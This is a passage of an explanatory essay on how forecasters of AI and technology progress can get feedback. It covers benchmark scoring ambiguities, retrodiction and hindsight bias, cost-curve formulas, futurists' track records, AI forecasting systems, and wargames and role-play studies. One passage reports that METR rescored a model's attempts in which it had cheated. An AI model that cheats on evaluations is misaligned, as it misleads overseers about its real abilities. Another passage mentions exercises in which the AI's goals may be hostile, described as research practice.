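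The forecaster may get no feedback on her next prediction. For a model released another 182 days after Opus 4.6, the slower trend gives a horizon of 22 hours and the faster one gives 49. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so those tasks can't reliably show which forecast was closer, even though the two differ by 27 hours.

Unlike rain gauges, AI tests often don't stay useful for long. Sarma and colleagues write that leading AI tests often saturate within two years of release, meaning the best models score so well that the test no longer separates them. A forecaster who makes one forecast a year gets about two attempts at such a test before she has to start on a new one. Her experience may help, but she also has to learn how hard the new test is.

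### When the result depends on the scoring

Sometimes a test produces several results, depending on how it is scored. METR calculated 50% horizons of 11 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They differ only in how METR scored attempts in which the model had cheated. Going from 11 hours to 270 takes about 4.6 doublings, so the scoring rule can change the result as much as a year of progress would, even at a rate of one doubling every 89 days.

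ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, has a similar problem because scores can depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and, on the same day, 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. A forecaster who had predicted 80% was either about 17 points too high or about 20 points too low, depending on the harness. Contest organisers can prevent arguments about who won by naming one harness in advance, but a forecaster who wants to know whether she overestimated the model still has to decide which score better reflects its ability.

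Rules about what counts can also reverse the lesson forecasters draw from a result. For MATH, Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* lists a median combined forecast of 76.3% and a result of 69.6%, so Metaculus users seem to have been too optimistic. But Steinhardt notes that the paper behind that result also contained a method that improved the score by about 10%, which did not count because it used training data that the rules excluded. Including it would have raised the score to at least 76.6%, making the same forecast slightly too low.

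Tests can also contain mistakes. The most accurate percentage forecast in the 2025 survey was for FrontierMath, but in June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version of the test that fixed errors in 42% of its problems. On SWE-Bench Verified, where the forecast of 88% was too high, Epoch AI's reviewer doubted that faulty questions had held scores down to about 80%. OpenAI then audited 138 of the 500 problems and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of those 138 had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. People who forecast 88% may have overestimated the models, but 88% may also have been a score that a model could hardly reach by writing correct solutions.

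Questions that depend on human judgment have their own ambiguities. Researchers in the 2016 survey forecast that AI would reach the history essay milestone in 2023, and Alexander judged that it did. Another person who graded the same list that year counted the milestone as unmet because he could find no essay written entirely by ChatGPT that had earned high marks. The forecaster in *Hurtling through 2026* predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. After a run of AI-proved theorems, that prediction seemed clearly wrong, but closer inspection made this less certain.

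Yearly AI forecasts can still be useful practice. A forecaster can track several measures, choose the scoring rules before she sees the results, and treat a miss of a few points as noise. She can also check her reasons as well as her number, as Steinhardt did. But checking forecasts this way takes much more work and judgment than reading a rain gauge, and two careful forecasters could draw opposite lessons from the same result.

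### From test scores to the economy

Forecasters who learn to predict test scores may still not know what those scores mean for society. In the 2025 survey, the largest error was on the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median forecast was $16 billion, little more than half the true figure of $30.4 billion. Only 58% of respondents' 80% ranges contained the true figure, the lowest share for any question.

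Part of this error came from old data. The survey gave people a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, but by the end of that year OpenAI and Anthropic alone were at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $21.8 billion, so the old figure explains roughly 40% of the shortfall. Most of the rest came from underestimating growth, since revenue grew about 4.8-fold in the year.

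The same forecasters overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but 0.625% did. Some had expected job losses and safety worries to attract far more attention than they did. If the forecasters had responded to their error on revenue by raising all their estimates of AI's effects, their forecast of public concern would have been worse.

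They also predicted how OpenAI would rate the dangers of its own models, with mixed results. They gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for cybersecurity risk and a 65% chance that it would raise its rating for the risk of models acting autonomously, and both ratings rose. The rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks also rose, but they had given that only a 30% chance. Many had not expected models to give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons. A fourth question, about persuasion, could not be resolved because OpenAI dropped that category from its framework.

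Epoch AI's reviewer suggests that forecasters did worse on real-world effects partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from. If so, better statistics on revenue, use and employment would help. But two economic or social questions and a few risk ratings are too little evidence to say how well skill at forecasting test scores transfers to real-world effects. To measure that, researchers would have to check whether the people who forecast test scores best also did best on revenue and public concern.

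Good forecasts of test scores also do little to settle the larger disagreement about timing. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 predicted faster progress on some tests than people who expected this later. But the two groups were about equally accurate across the five tests, and the later group's slightly higher accuracy could easily have been chance ($p = 0.39$).

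Two people can agree about every test score and still disagree by decades about when AI will have broad human-level abilities. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, expects such AI much sooner than Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize. Epoch AI's reviewer says a crucial difference between them is how much they think people can learn from test scores about progress towards such AI. Either of them could forecast scores perfectly for ten years without finding out who is right about that.

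An AI system that forecasts would face the same gap. The best forecasting programs came close to Metaculus's professionals in summer 2026, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found no significant difference between them. But that comparison also relied on questions that had resolved.

LEAP does include questions closer to the economy, such as what share of new hires at 15 large technology companies will have no more than a year's experience. The share was 7% at the time of the survey, down from 15% in 2023, and the median expert expected it to stay near 7% through 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for forecasts for 2026, 2030 and 2040, so panelists will get the first answer soon but wait four more years for the next. A low figure for 2026 would fit the view that AI is replacing junior staff, but some panelists expected low hiring for other economic reasons, and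 panelists who forecast the same number would get the same score whatever their reasons.

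## Can past technology transitions serve as training cases?

A forecaster could avoid a twenty-year wait for results by practicing on questions from the past. A trainer gives her evidence from 1900 and asks about 1920. She writes down a probability, then learns what happened. This exercise is called retrodiction, which means forecasting a past event using only the information available before it. She could make ten twenty-year forecasts in an afternoon, far more than she could make in a career if she waited for each result.

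In 2022 the group Sage launched Pastcasting, a website for this kind of practice. It takes resolved questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Good Judgment Open and asks users to forecast them as of a date before the answer was known. Users can search for pages published before that date, and they see the outcome soon after entering a probability. Their score measures how much they beat the human crowd's forecast on that date, so matching the crowd scores zero. They can skip any question whose answer they remember.

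Keeping the answer hidden is hard. One early user found the outcome in the descriptions of two of the 30 questions he looked at. Another said he couldn't tell whether the site was making him a better forecaster, and no published trial seems to have compared people who practised on it with people who didn't. The laboratory experiments on feedback suggest that practice would at least improve users' calibration. But most of the questions run for months or a few years, because the sites that supply them are young, so practising twenty-year forecasts requires older cases.

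### Factory motors as seen from 1900

In 1900 most American factories ran on steam or water power. A large engine turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the factories' mechanical power. A trainer might ask trainees for the probability that motors will supply more than half of that power by 1920.

The packet could contain census figures on factory power, prices for coal and electricity, and engineers' arguments from trade journals. It could describe a cotton mill in Columbia, South Carolina, which had run on electric motors since 1894. It should leave out anything people understood only later, such as how much a factory gained once its owner gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work.

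Motors did pass half by about 1920, so a forecaster who said 30% gets a Brier score of 0.49. The trainer can then ask whether motors had brought a surge in factory productivity by that date. The surge didn't come until the 1920s, and the economic historian Paul David argued in 1990 that it took so long partly because owners had to replace old buildings and learn new layouts. Someone who gets the first question right and the second one wrong learns that a technology can spread widely long before it has much effect on output, which questions about AI test scores couldn't teach.

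The trainer can give the answer away even if every document in the packet dates from before 1900. Engineers of the time also promoted compressed air and gas engines, but a trainer in 2026 will probably ask about electric motors because they won. A learner who realises this can say yes without opening the packet. The threshold is also a clue if the trainer picked "half by 1920" after looking up when motors reached half. Historians have written about the Columbia mill because it turned out to be a pioneer, while records of owners who tried motors and went back to steam are probably harder to find.

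A better method would be to open a trade journal from 1900 at random and write questions, each with several thresholds, about every source of power advertised in it. The choice of question then reveals less about the answer, but the learner still knows that factories now run on electricity. The trainer could call the motor "technology B" and disguise the figures, but then an engineer couldn't use what she knows about motors.

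### Hindsight bias

An honest learner cannot simply ignore what she knows. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested this in experiments he published in 1975. In one, people read a passage about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and gave probabilities to four possible outcomes. Those who were not told the ending gave a British victory 34% on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. Another group, told that the Gurkhas had won, gave a Gurkha victory 38%, compared with 21% among people who were not told an ending.

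In a second experiment, he asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, but knowing it still raised their estimates. This hindsight bias can look like skill. If the British win, a forecast that gave them a 34% chance gets a Brier score of 0.44, and one that gave them 57% gets 0.18. The second forecaster looks far better, although her only advantage was a hint about the outcome.

One way round the problem is to use outcomes that the learner can't know. *Predicting the Past* (Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2025) proposes tournaments in which organisers choose newly released archival documents, give historians the background, and ask what the documents will show. Britain's National Archives holds back many government files for twenty years, so new answers keep becoming available. Gill and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how far skill at such questions would generalise,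 and they see the tournaments as a way to find out.

Old company records could provide similar questions about technology, such as whether a particular mill's costs fell after it installed motors. Answering them might be good practice for judging single firms. But this method can't hide the outcome of a transition large enough to compare with transformative AI, because learners can find it in history textbooks.

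### Which cases belong in the set?

A training set of famous technologies will consist mostly of successes. Someone who practises on railways, electricity and the internet could score very well by always predicting rapid growth, but would then do badly on supersonic airliners. The set also needs technologies that experts once took seriously but that stalled.

There are also fewer separate cases than a list of inventions suggests. Electric motors, cars and telephones spread through the same countries in the same decades, with a world war in the middle, so a learner who underestimates all three may have made only one mistake.

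AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in past technologies, which could provide a base rate for surprises. By 2020 it had examined 37 technological trends and found ten events that each advanced a measure by more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. These included the first nuclear weapons and the *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s that was far larger than any before it and lost its owners a lot of money. So a huge jump on one measure need not transform anything. The researchers chose many of the trends because someone had suggested they contained a jump, which probably makes jumps look more common than they are.

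Even with a fair set of cases, the learner has to decide which ones resemble AI. Factory electrification suggests a delay of decades between a working technology and its economic effect, whereas nuclear weapons changed military planning within a few years. She could practise on both and try to learn what distinguishes slow transitions from fast ones, such as whether users have to rebuild their premises. Firms don't have to rebuild to use AI software, but they may have to reorganise their work to benefit from it, as mill owners did. She can't tell from her score on old cases which of these facts will matter more for AI.

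### Forecasting with formulas

Researchers can test a formula on the past without worrying about hindsight bias, because a formula has no memory of what happened. They fit it to data up to some year, forecast later years, and compare the forecasts with the actual outcomes, a method called hindcasting.

Two rules for the cost of a technology do well in such tests. Moore's law, in its general form, makes cost fall at a constant rate over time:

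$$p_t = p_0 e^{\mu t}$$

Here $p_t$ is the cost in year $t$, and $\mu$ is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper. Wright's law makes cost depend on experience, measured by the total number of units produced so far, $x_t$:

$$p_t = b\,x_t^{-w}$$

If each doubling of total production cuts the cost by 20%, then $w \approx 0.32$.

Béla Nagy and colleagues compared six such rules on 62 technologies in 2013. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, report that Moore's and Wright's laws roughly tied for first place. A tie makes sense if production grows exponentially, because the two laws then give identical forecasts. If production doubles every two years, for example, a 20% fall in cost per doubling is the same as a fall of about 10.6% a year. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) tested the laws again and found that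 Wright's was only slightly better and that both usually erred in the same direction, so their agreement is weak evidence that a forecast is right.

Farmer and Lafond also worked out how far such forecasts are likely to miss. They treated each year's change in the logarithm of cost as the average change plus a random shock. Shocks accumulate, so a bad year affects all later ones. Suppose someone estimates the trend and the size of a typical yearly shock, $\hat{K}$, from the last $m$ yearly changes. The expected squared error $\tau$ years ahead, measured in units of $\hat{K}^2$, is

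$$\frac{m-1}{m-3}\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The first term in the brackets comes from future shocks. The second comes from having estimated the trend imperfectly, and it grows much faster.

Take a product that costs $100 and has become about 10% cheaper each year for 20 years ($\mu = -0.10$), with $\hat{K} = 0.10$:

| Years ahead | Forecast | One typical error either way |
|---|---|---|
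| 1 | $90 | $81 to $101 |
| 5 | $61 | $47 to $79 |
| 10 | $37 | $24 to $55 |
| 20 | $14 | $7 to $26 |

At twenty years the typical error is a factor of about 2. With only five years of data it would be a factor of about 4, because the trend would be so uncertain. Many measures of AI progress don't go back much further than five years.

Farmer and Lafond's exercise produced 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to twenty years ahead, which is far more than a person could make. After an adjustment for shocks that persist from one year to the next, the formula described the errors well. The test still used some knowledge of the future, because they began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear electricity. A forecaster in 1960 could not have known to leave nuclear power out. For several decades, experts' forecasts of its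 costs in the United States were too low by a factor of about three.

Forecasters have also underestimated progress. The review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a comparison of expert forecasts and formulas for six energy technologies. All the methods tended to predict that costs would fall more slowly than they did.

Forecasters could learn how wide their ranges should be by practising on historical cost curves. But even a perfect forecast of electric motor prices would not have shown when owners would rearrange their factories.

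### How well did past forecasters do?

Predictions that people made in the past cover more of what matters, including whether anyone would use a technology, but they are much harder to score. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, searched for evaluations of forecasts at least ten years ahead and found it difficult to learn much from them.

Some forecasts were precise enough to check. In 1972 someone predicted that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, and the actual figure was about 370. But a 1964 forecast was that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. It came true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands of people or billions. Hardly any of the forecasters stated probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration, and there is seldom a simple rule to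 compare their forecasts with. Muehlhauser commissioned the researcher Carie Mullins to do a new study of long-range forecasts, with a plan registered in advance, but its results were hard to interpret for some of the same reasons.

Richard Albright's 2002 study assessed the 100 likely technical innovations listed in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. His panel judged about 45% of the forecasts accurate overall, but about 80% of those on computers and communications. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, thought Kahn and Wiener were grossly overconfident, because he took them to be claiming 90 to 95% confidence.

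In 2013, Fye and colleagues compared nine features of technology forecasts and found that only two clearly affected accuracy. Short-range forecasts did better than long-range ones, and quantitative methods did better than qualitative ones. Ray Kurzweil's 1999 predictions were also less accurate at longer range, according to Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. Among those for 2009, about as many were true or weakly true as false or weakly false, but among those for 2019, the false ones outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one. But Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti judged long-range forecasts of military technology, made in the 1990s for about 2020, to be quite accurate, especially for information technology.

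Karnofsky wanted a sample of people who had not become famous for being right. He asked the firm Arb Research to score the nonfiction predictions of three science fiction writers, and Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3’s predictive performance*, summed the writers up as neither great nor terrible. These are the results for predictions at least 30 years ahead:

| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Correct, leaving out ambiguous | Correct among difficult ones |
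|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% |
| Arthur C. Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% |
| Robert Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% |

In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by 2014 and that people would read documents on their phone screens, but he wrongly expected ground vehicles to hover. Karnofsky finds Asimov's record impressive for such casual guesses and thinks today's much more careful forecasts about AI deserve more trust.

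The table is open to very different interpretations. Asimov's score would be 35% if every ambiguous prediction counted as wrong and 56% if every one counted as right. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so the scorers usually assigned them the average time horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. The scorers also knew what had happened when they rated how difficult each prediction had been, and Fischhoff's results suggest that this would make correct predictions look easier than they were. Being more careful than Asimov doesn't guarantee being more accurate, since nobody has scored careful forecasts of this kind over 30 years.

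A learner can use these records to check her own confidence. If roughly half of bold long-range predictions come true, she needs an unusually good reason to give hers a 90% chance. But half is only a rough guide. Karnofsky cites two other studies with overall accuracy rates of 76% and 37%, and nobody can tell which forecasters were better without knowing how hard the predictions were.

### AI systems that practise on the past

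Language models can attempt more past questions than any person could. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,417 past questions and a fixed set of 15 million documents that an AI system can use to research each question offline before forecasting it. The question set is large enough to detect a difference of 0.004 in Brier score.

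FutureSearch (2026), the company behind that test, explains why live questions are a poor way to improve a forecasting program. A tournament season has only a few hundred questions, and by the next season the news, the questions and the rival programs have all changed. With past questions, developers can compare last quarter's instructions with this quarter's while holding everything else constant. They can also erase the program's memory and have it try the same question again, which is impossible with a human forecaster.

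This is a practice loop, but the developers are often the ones who learn from it, because they see the errors and rewrite the instructions. Training the model itself on past outcomes is harder. Paleka, Goel and colleagues noted in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) that the best systems up to then had mostly used general models with no special training in forecasting. If a model trains on who won an election and then on a question about who would win the primaries, it already has the answer. Sorting the questions by date fixes this, but then the model has always trained on what happened just before each event, so it only practises short-range forecasting.

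Large sets of past forecasting questions can contain hidden clues, as the history packet can. Suppose that in 2021 someone asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a 2025 test limited to resolved questions could include this one only if she had already died. Given the test's date and that limit, a model can deduce that the answer is no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set, and at least 10% in another, allowed this kind of reasoning.

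Search engines also leak information about later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and allowed only pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only after the pandemic began. The model's own training text can be a worse source of leaks. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) points out that a model reading a 2021 statement from the US central bank may remember that inflation then rose, so it doesn't have to infer this from the statement. Unlike Fischhoff's readers, the model may have seen the outcome thousands of times. Paleka and colleagues argue that these leaks make the results hard to trust, but they don't claim to have proved that the leaks inflated anyone's results.

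Questions about the future avoid the problem, and AI systems have recently done very well on them. Metaculus (2026) launched a running comparison of AI and human forecasters in February, when its professionals were still ahead, and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. In July the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench, a regularly updated set of questions. Parity here means that the two are statistically indistinguishable (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). In September an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*).

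These results are strong evidence of skill on questions that resolve within months, but weaker evidence that AI forecasts better than the best people. *Tetlock Among the Machines* compares tournament wins to exhibition matches because the tournaments aren't strict head-to-head contests. AI systems may also be able to look up human forecasts on the same questions. In an early version of ForecastBench, half of the 6,402 questions came from one database of armed conflicts and followed a few templates.

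One developer turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, the sixth-best return in its history. The profit is impressive, but Kalshi has so many traders that a few would have done extremely well by luck.

### Events without precedent

According to *Tetlock Among the Machines*, an AI system's great advantage is that it can do a person's week of research in half an hour and base almost every part of a forecast on historical frequencies. This helps least when there are hardly any past cases to count, as with the arrival of transformative AI, where the system has the same two revolutions to work from as human forecasters.

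The skill already shows signs of weakening outside ordinary questions. In a test about a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that researchers expect this ability to improve gradually but think it still falls short of the top superforecasters' ability.

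*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking FutureSearch's system whether the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. After five minutes of research, it gave a probability of 7%. Its reasons were sensible, including the number of different viruses and the slow pace of vaccine trials, but it added that halving the rate would be extremely hard "without transformative AI acceleration". If the 7% leaves that acceleration out, it depends on a forecast about transformative AI, which the system's record on short-range questions has not tested.

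Researchers could test AI systems on periods that contain a sharp break, such as by asking a model whose training text ends in 2018 about 2020. But Paleka and colleagues point out that the pandemic affected almost every question about the real world, so a thousand questions about 2020 would be close to a single test. Testing on more breaks would require models whose training text ends at many different dates. *Reading or Remembering?* uses a series of such models to check what models remember. A model that had read nothing written after 1900 could attempt the question about factory motors without knowing the answer. However, it would have far less text to learn from, and somebody who knew that motors won would still have chosen the question.

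## Can simulations, tabletop exercises and wargames replace real outcomes?

A forecaster who practises on past events may already know how they turned out. Simulations avoid this problem because their outcomes aren't settled until people play them. Governments and research groups now run many exercises in which people spend a few hours acting out a crisis or a race to build advanced AI. Players see the results of each decision within minutes and can play again the next day, but someone has to invent those results.

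Whether an exercise can replace real outcomes depends on what it is meant to train. It may train people to carry out a procedure, such as calling the right people when someone steals a dangerous AI system. It may train them to anticipate what others will do, such as whether a rival government would accept inspections. Or it may train them to forecast how likely an event is, such as a theft by 2030. An official could learn the procedure perfectly without learning how likely she is to need it.

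### Simulators that match the real thing

Airline pilots practise engine failures in simulators because real ones are rare and dangerous. This practice is useful because the simulator responds as the aircraft would. Before an airline can use a simulator for official training, regulators check that its responses match measurements from test flights within set tolerances. A 1992 review of experiments found that jet pilots who trained in both simulators and aircraft generally did better than those who trained only in aircraft.

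Trainees can learn the wrong lesson from a simulator that nobody has checked against reality. In November 2001, American Airlines Flight 587 flew into the wake of another airliner shortly after leaving New York. The first officer pushed the rudder hard from side to side until the tail fin broke off, and 265 people died. US accident investigators listed the airline's training as a contributing factor. In one simulator exercise, a wake rolled the aircraft steeply while the software briefly disabled the controls, so that trainees would have a large roll to recover from. The investigators thought this could have given pilots an exaggerated idea of how wakes affect an aircraft and how strongly to react. Trainees got immediate feedback in the exercise, but the course designers had invented the event they were practising for.

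The US National Weather Service trains forecasters on real storms instead of invented ones. Its Weather Event Simulator, introduced around 2001, replays stored radar data at the original speed. A trainee decides when to issue a tornado warning, then compares her decisions with reports of where tornadoes touched down. This form of retrodiction works well because hardly anyone remembers the radar images from a particular afternoon in another state, and because the next storm will follow the same physics.

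Simulators for managers are harder to check. One that Sterman built at MIT puts students in charge of People Express, an American airline that started flying in 1981, grew very quickly and was in serious trouble by 1986. Designers can check whether the airline's real decisions, entered into the simulator, roughly reproduce its real growth and losses. But many different models could fit the history of one company. If a student charges higher fares than the airline did, she finds out only what the designers think would have happened.

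### How an AI exercise works

Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2019), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, describe an early version of Intelligence Rising, one of the best-known AI exercises. They had tried various forms of the game at over 30 events, with between 3 and 70 participants. The more structured form has eight players and goes like this:

1. Two players lead the US government, two lead the Chinese government, and two each run the technology companies Alphabet and Tencent. Each player gets a sheet describing their character and organisation.
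2. In each turn, which represents a year or two, players negotiate and then choose public and secret actions. They might tax a technology company, hire away a rival's researchers or spy on its laboratory.
3. Each organisation divides a limited supply of AI "talent" between research and products. Some technologies become available only after players have developed earlier ones. Players roll one die for each unit of talent on a project to see whether it succeeds.
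4. The facilitator decides what the other actions achieve, sometimes with the help of a random number, and announces the new state of the world.
5. After the last turn (games usually have four to eight), the facilitator reveals anything still secret. Players discuss what surprised them and can dispute the facilitator's decisions.

In one looser game, three players acted as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. Its story ended in 2035, with unemployment at 17.1%, most people content because of a universal basic income, and China preparing to build a small city on Mars. The facilitator decided how fast technology advanced and what the players' actions achieved, so the 17.1% figure is not a measurement.

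Avin and colleagues noticed that in almost every game, players kept developing more advanced AI even when its value was unclear and earlier advances had proved dangerous. They also noticed that players usually needed some cooperation on safety to get a good outcome, and found it easier to agree if they started early or had just seen a major accident. The game's developers later reviewed 43 games, relying mainly on the facilitators' experience, and again stressed the dangers of a race and the value of international agreements.

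These observations are useful evidence about the players, but weaker evidence about the people they represented. Many players had some idea of what a US president wants, but far fewer knew how the head of an AI laboratory thinks. Most said they would like to play again. There is no sign that anyone scored the players' forecasts before and after a game.

### Exercises since 2025

The AI Futures Project ran about 25 tabletop exercises while writing *AI 2027* and has run more since. One participant plays the AI systems and draws their goals at random, so the other players don't know whether the AI is on their side. Other groups have borrowed the format. *AGI × Animals Wargame* describes an adaptation for animal advocates, with four rounds in three hours. Its organisers admit they wrote the starting forecast as amateurs.

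The research organisation RAND runs a shorter exercise called Day After AGI. Players act as the US president's most senior security advisers and have about two hours to recommend a response to a crisis. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) explain in *Infinite Potential* that each scenario is meant to be both an emergency and a sign that transformative AI may be on its way. By the time Rich Girven described the project, his team had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios, totalling more than 1,400 player hours. At about two hours each, that is about 13 players per session. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now reports hundreds of simulations.

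The lessons RAND draws are mostly about preparation. In another *Infinite Potential* report, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) used four sessions of a "Robot Insurgency" scenario to study how the United States should prepare and respond. In the same series, after a scenario about biological threats, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) suggested better systems for detecting outbreaks and more intelligence work, and playbooks for using them.

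*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on similar exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In Canada, the think tank CIGI and the government's Privy Council Office held a full-day exercise in spring 2025. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, CIGI calls the findings preliminary but urges governments to act immediately on the most challenging scenarios, partly because it says they are becoming more plausible. They may be, but discussing scenarios for a day can't show how plausible they are.

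None of these organisations seems to have measured participants' forecasting before and after an exercise. That is reasonable if the aim is to prepare officials for an emergency, but it means hundreds of sessions have produced almost no evidence about whether exercises train forecasters.

### Can role-play predict what people will do?

In 1999, when New Zealand was about to split up its state electricity generator, executives at a rival company, Contact Energy, acted out the roles of the new competitors in a simulated electricity market to learn how they would behave. The result was so unlike what the executives expected that they ignored it. One of the company's managers later said that the exercise "had already foretold the future", and ignoring it hurt the company.

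Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, tells this story and then tests whether it was a fluke. He compared three ways of forecasting the decisions made in six real conflicts, most of which he had disguised or expected people not to recognise. Some people, mostly students, read a description and chose the most likely decision from a list. Game theorists, who study strategic decisions mathematically, did the same using their expertise. Other students each took on one role and acted out the conflict with the people playing the other roles. The decision each group reached counted as its forecast.

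The role-players were right 64% of the time, the game theorists 37% and the people using unaided judgment 28%. Choosing from the list at random would have been right 27% of the time.

Critics suggested that other kinds of conflict might suit game theory better. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, therefore added three conflicts of types that game theorists had themselves tried to forecast. He also left out one of the original six, about a drug company's board, in which the two sides never met. Game theorists had beaten role-players on that one, by 84% to 76%. The results for the remaining eight were:

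| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgment | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' protest over government support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| American football players' pay | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| Appliance maker's offer to supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| Telephone company takeover | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| Steelmaker's investment decision | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
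| Employee's grievance over pay | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
| Iraq and Syria's dispute over river water | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses' pay dispute | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

Few people had expected this. Green and the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong (not the Armstrong who studied predictions of AI dates with Sotala) had asked 77 people with an interest in conflicts how accurate each method would be. Their median guesses were 50% for game theorists and 40% for role-players. Game theorists with more experience were not more accurate.

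The advantage seems to come from acting the conflict out with other people. In *Role thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2009) asked people to predict the outcomes of nine conflicts by imagining themselves in each side's position. Students were right 33% of the time and naval postgraduates 31%, hardly better than the 28% expected by chance. When groups acted out the roles, they were right 60% of the time. It is probably too hard for one person to work out in her head how an offer leads to an angry reply, a threat and then a compromise.

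The main weakness of this evidence is the small number of conflicts. Green collected 105 role-play forecasts for the eight in the table, but ten groups acting out the same nurses' dispute are not ten separate tests. If role-players and game theorists were equally good, the chance of role-players winning all eight would be

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^8 \approx 0.004$$

so luck is an unlikely explanation for these eight. Whether the result holds for conflicts in general depends on how typical they were, and the researchers chose them. Participants also picked from a short list that contained the right answer. In real conflicts, people often do something that nobody had put on a list.

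People who knew how the conflict had ended wrote at least some of the descriptions, so they may have left hints. But all three methods used the same descriptions, and hints don't seem to have helped the people who only read them. In *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, Armstrong (2002) argued that the biases in Green's first study favoured game theory, which would make role-play's real advantage larger. But much of the role-play data came from his own earlier research, so he was not a neutral judge. His *Role Playing* (2001) also describes how US officers acted out the bombing of North Vietnam and found that limited bombing would fail. The president later chose limited bombing, and it failed. However, people are more likely to retell this story because the exercise turned out to be right.

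Like role-play, systematically comparing a conflict with similar past ones beats unaided judgment. In Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, experts who forecast this way were right 45% of the time.

This is fairly good evidence that role-play can predict decisions, but it doesn't show that role-play trains anyone to predict them. Green's students didn't have to be good forecasters, and nobody tested whether they became better ones. Someone who wanted to know how two governments would settle a dispute over AI inspections could hire ten groups of students to act it out and count how often each outcome occurred.

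An exercise covering ten years of AI development involves a much longer chain of decisions than anything in Green's studies. If a game contained five decisions in a row, each with an independent 62% chance of matching reality, all five would match only about 9% of the time ($0.62^5 \approx 0.09$). Students can also draw on their own lives to understand why a nurse wants more pay, but not to understand an AI system with goals of its own. Role-playing can't show how soon engineers will be able to build such a system.

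### A history that can be run again

In about 2019 IARPA, which ran the tournament that the Good Judgment Project won, began a programme called FOCUS (Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings). A counterfactual forecast concerns what would have happened if something had gone differently. Intelligence analysts make such claims whenever they draw lessons from a failure, but nobody can check them because real history happens only once.

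FOCUS used simulated worlds, including the computer game Civilization V, in which rival civilisations develop technologies, trade and fight. Forecasters studied what had happened in a game and estimated how it would have gone if something had been different. The organisers could score these estimates because they could make the change and run the game again.

Suppose Rome has lost a war in the game, and the question is whether it would have won with a supply of iron. The organisers give Rome the iron and run the game 100 times. Rome wins 62 of them, so its chance of winning was about 62%, give or take 5 points. A forecaster who said 90% learns from this one question that her probability was much too high. Even a weather forecaster doesn't get feedback like this, because she sees each day only once and can't tell whether 90% was the right probability for that day.

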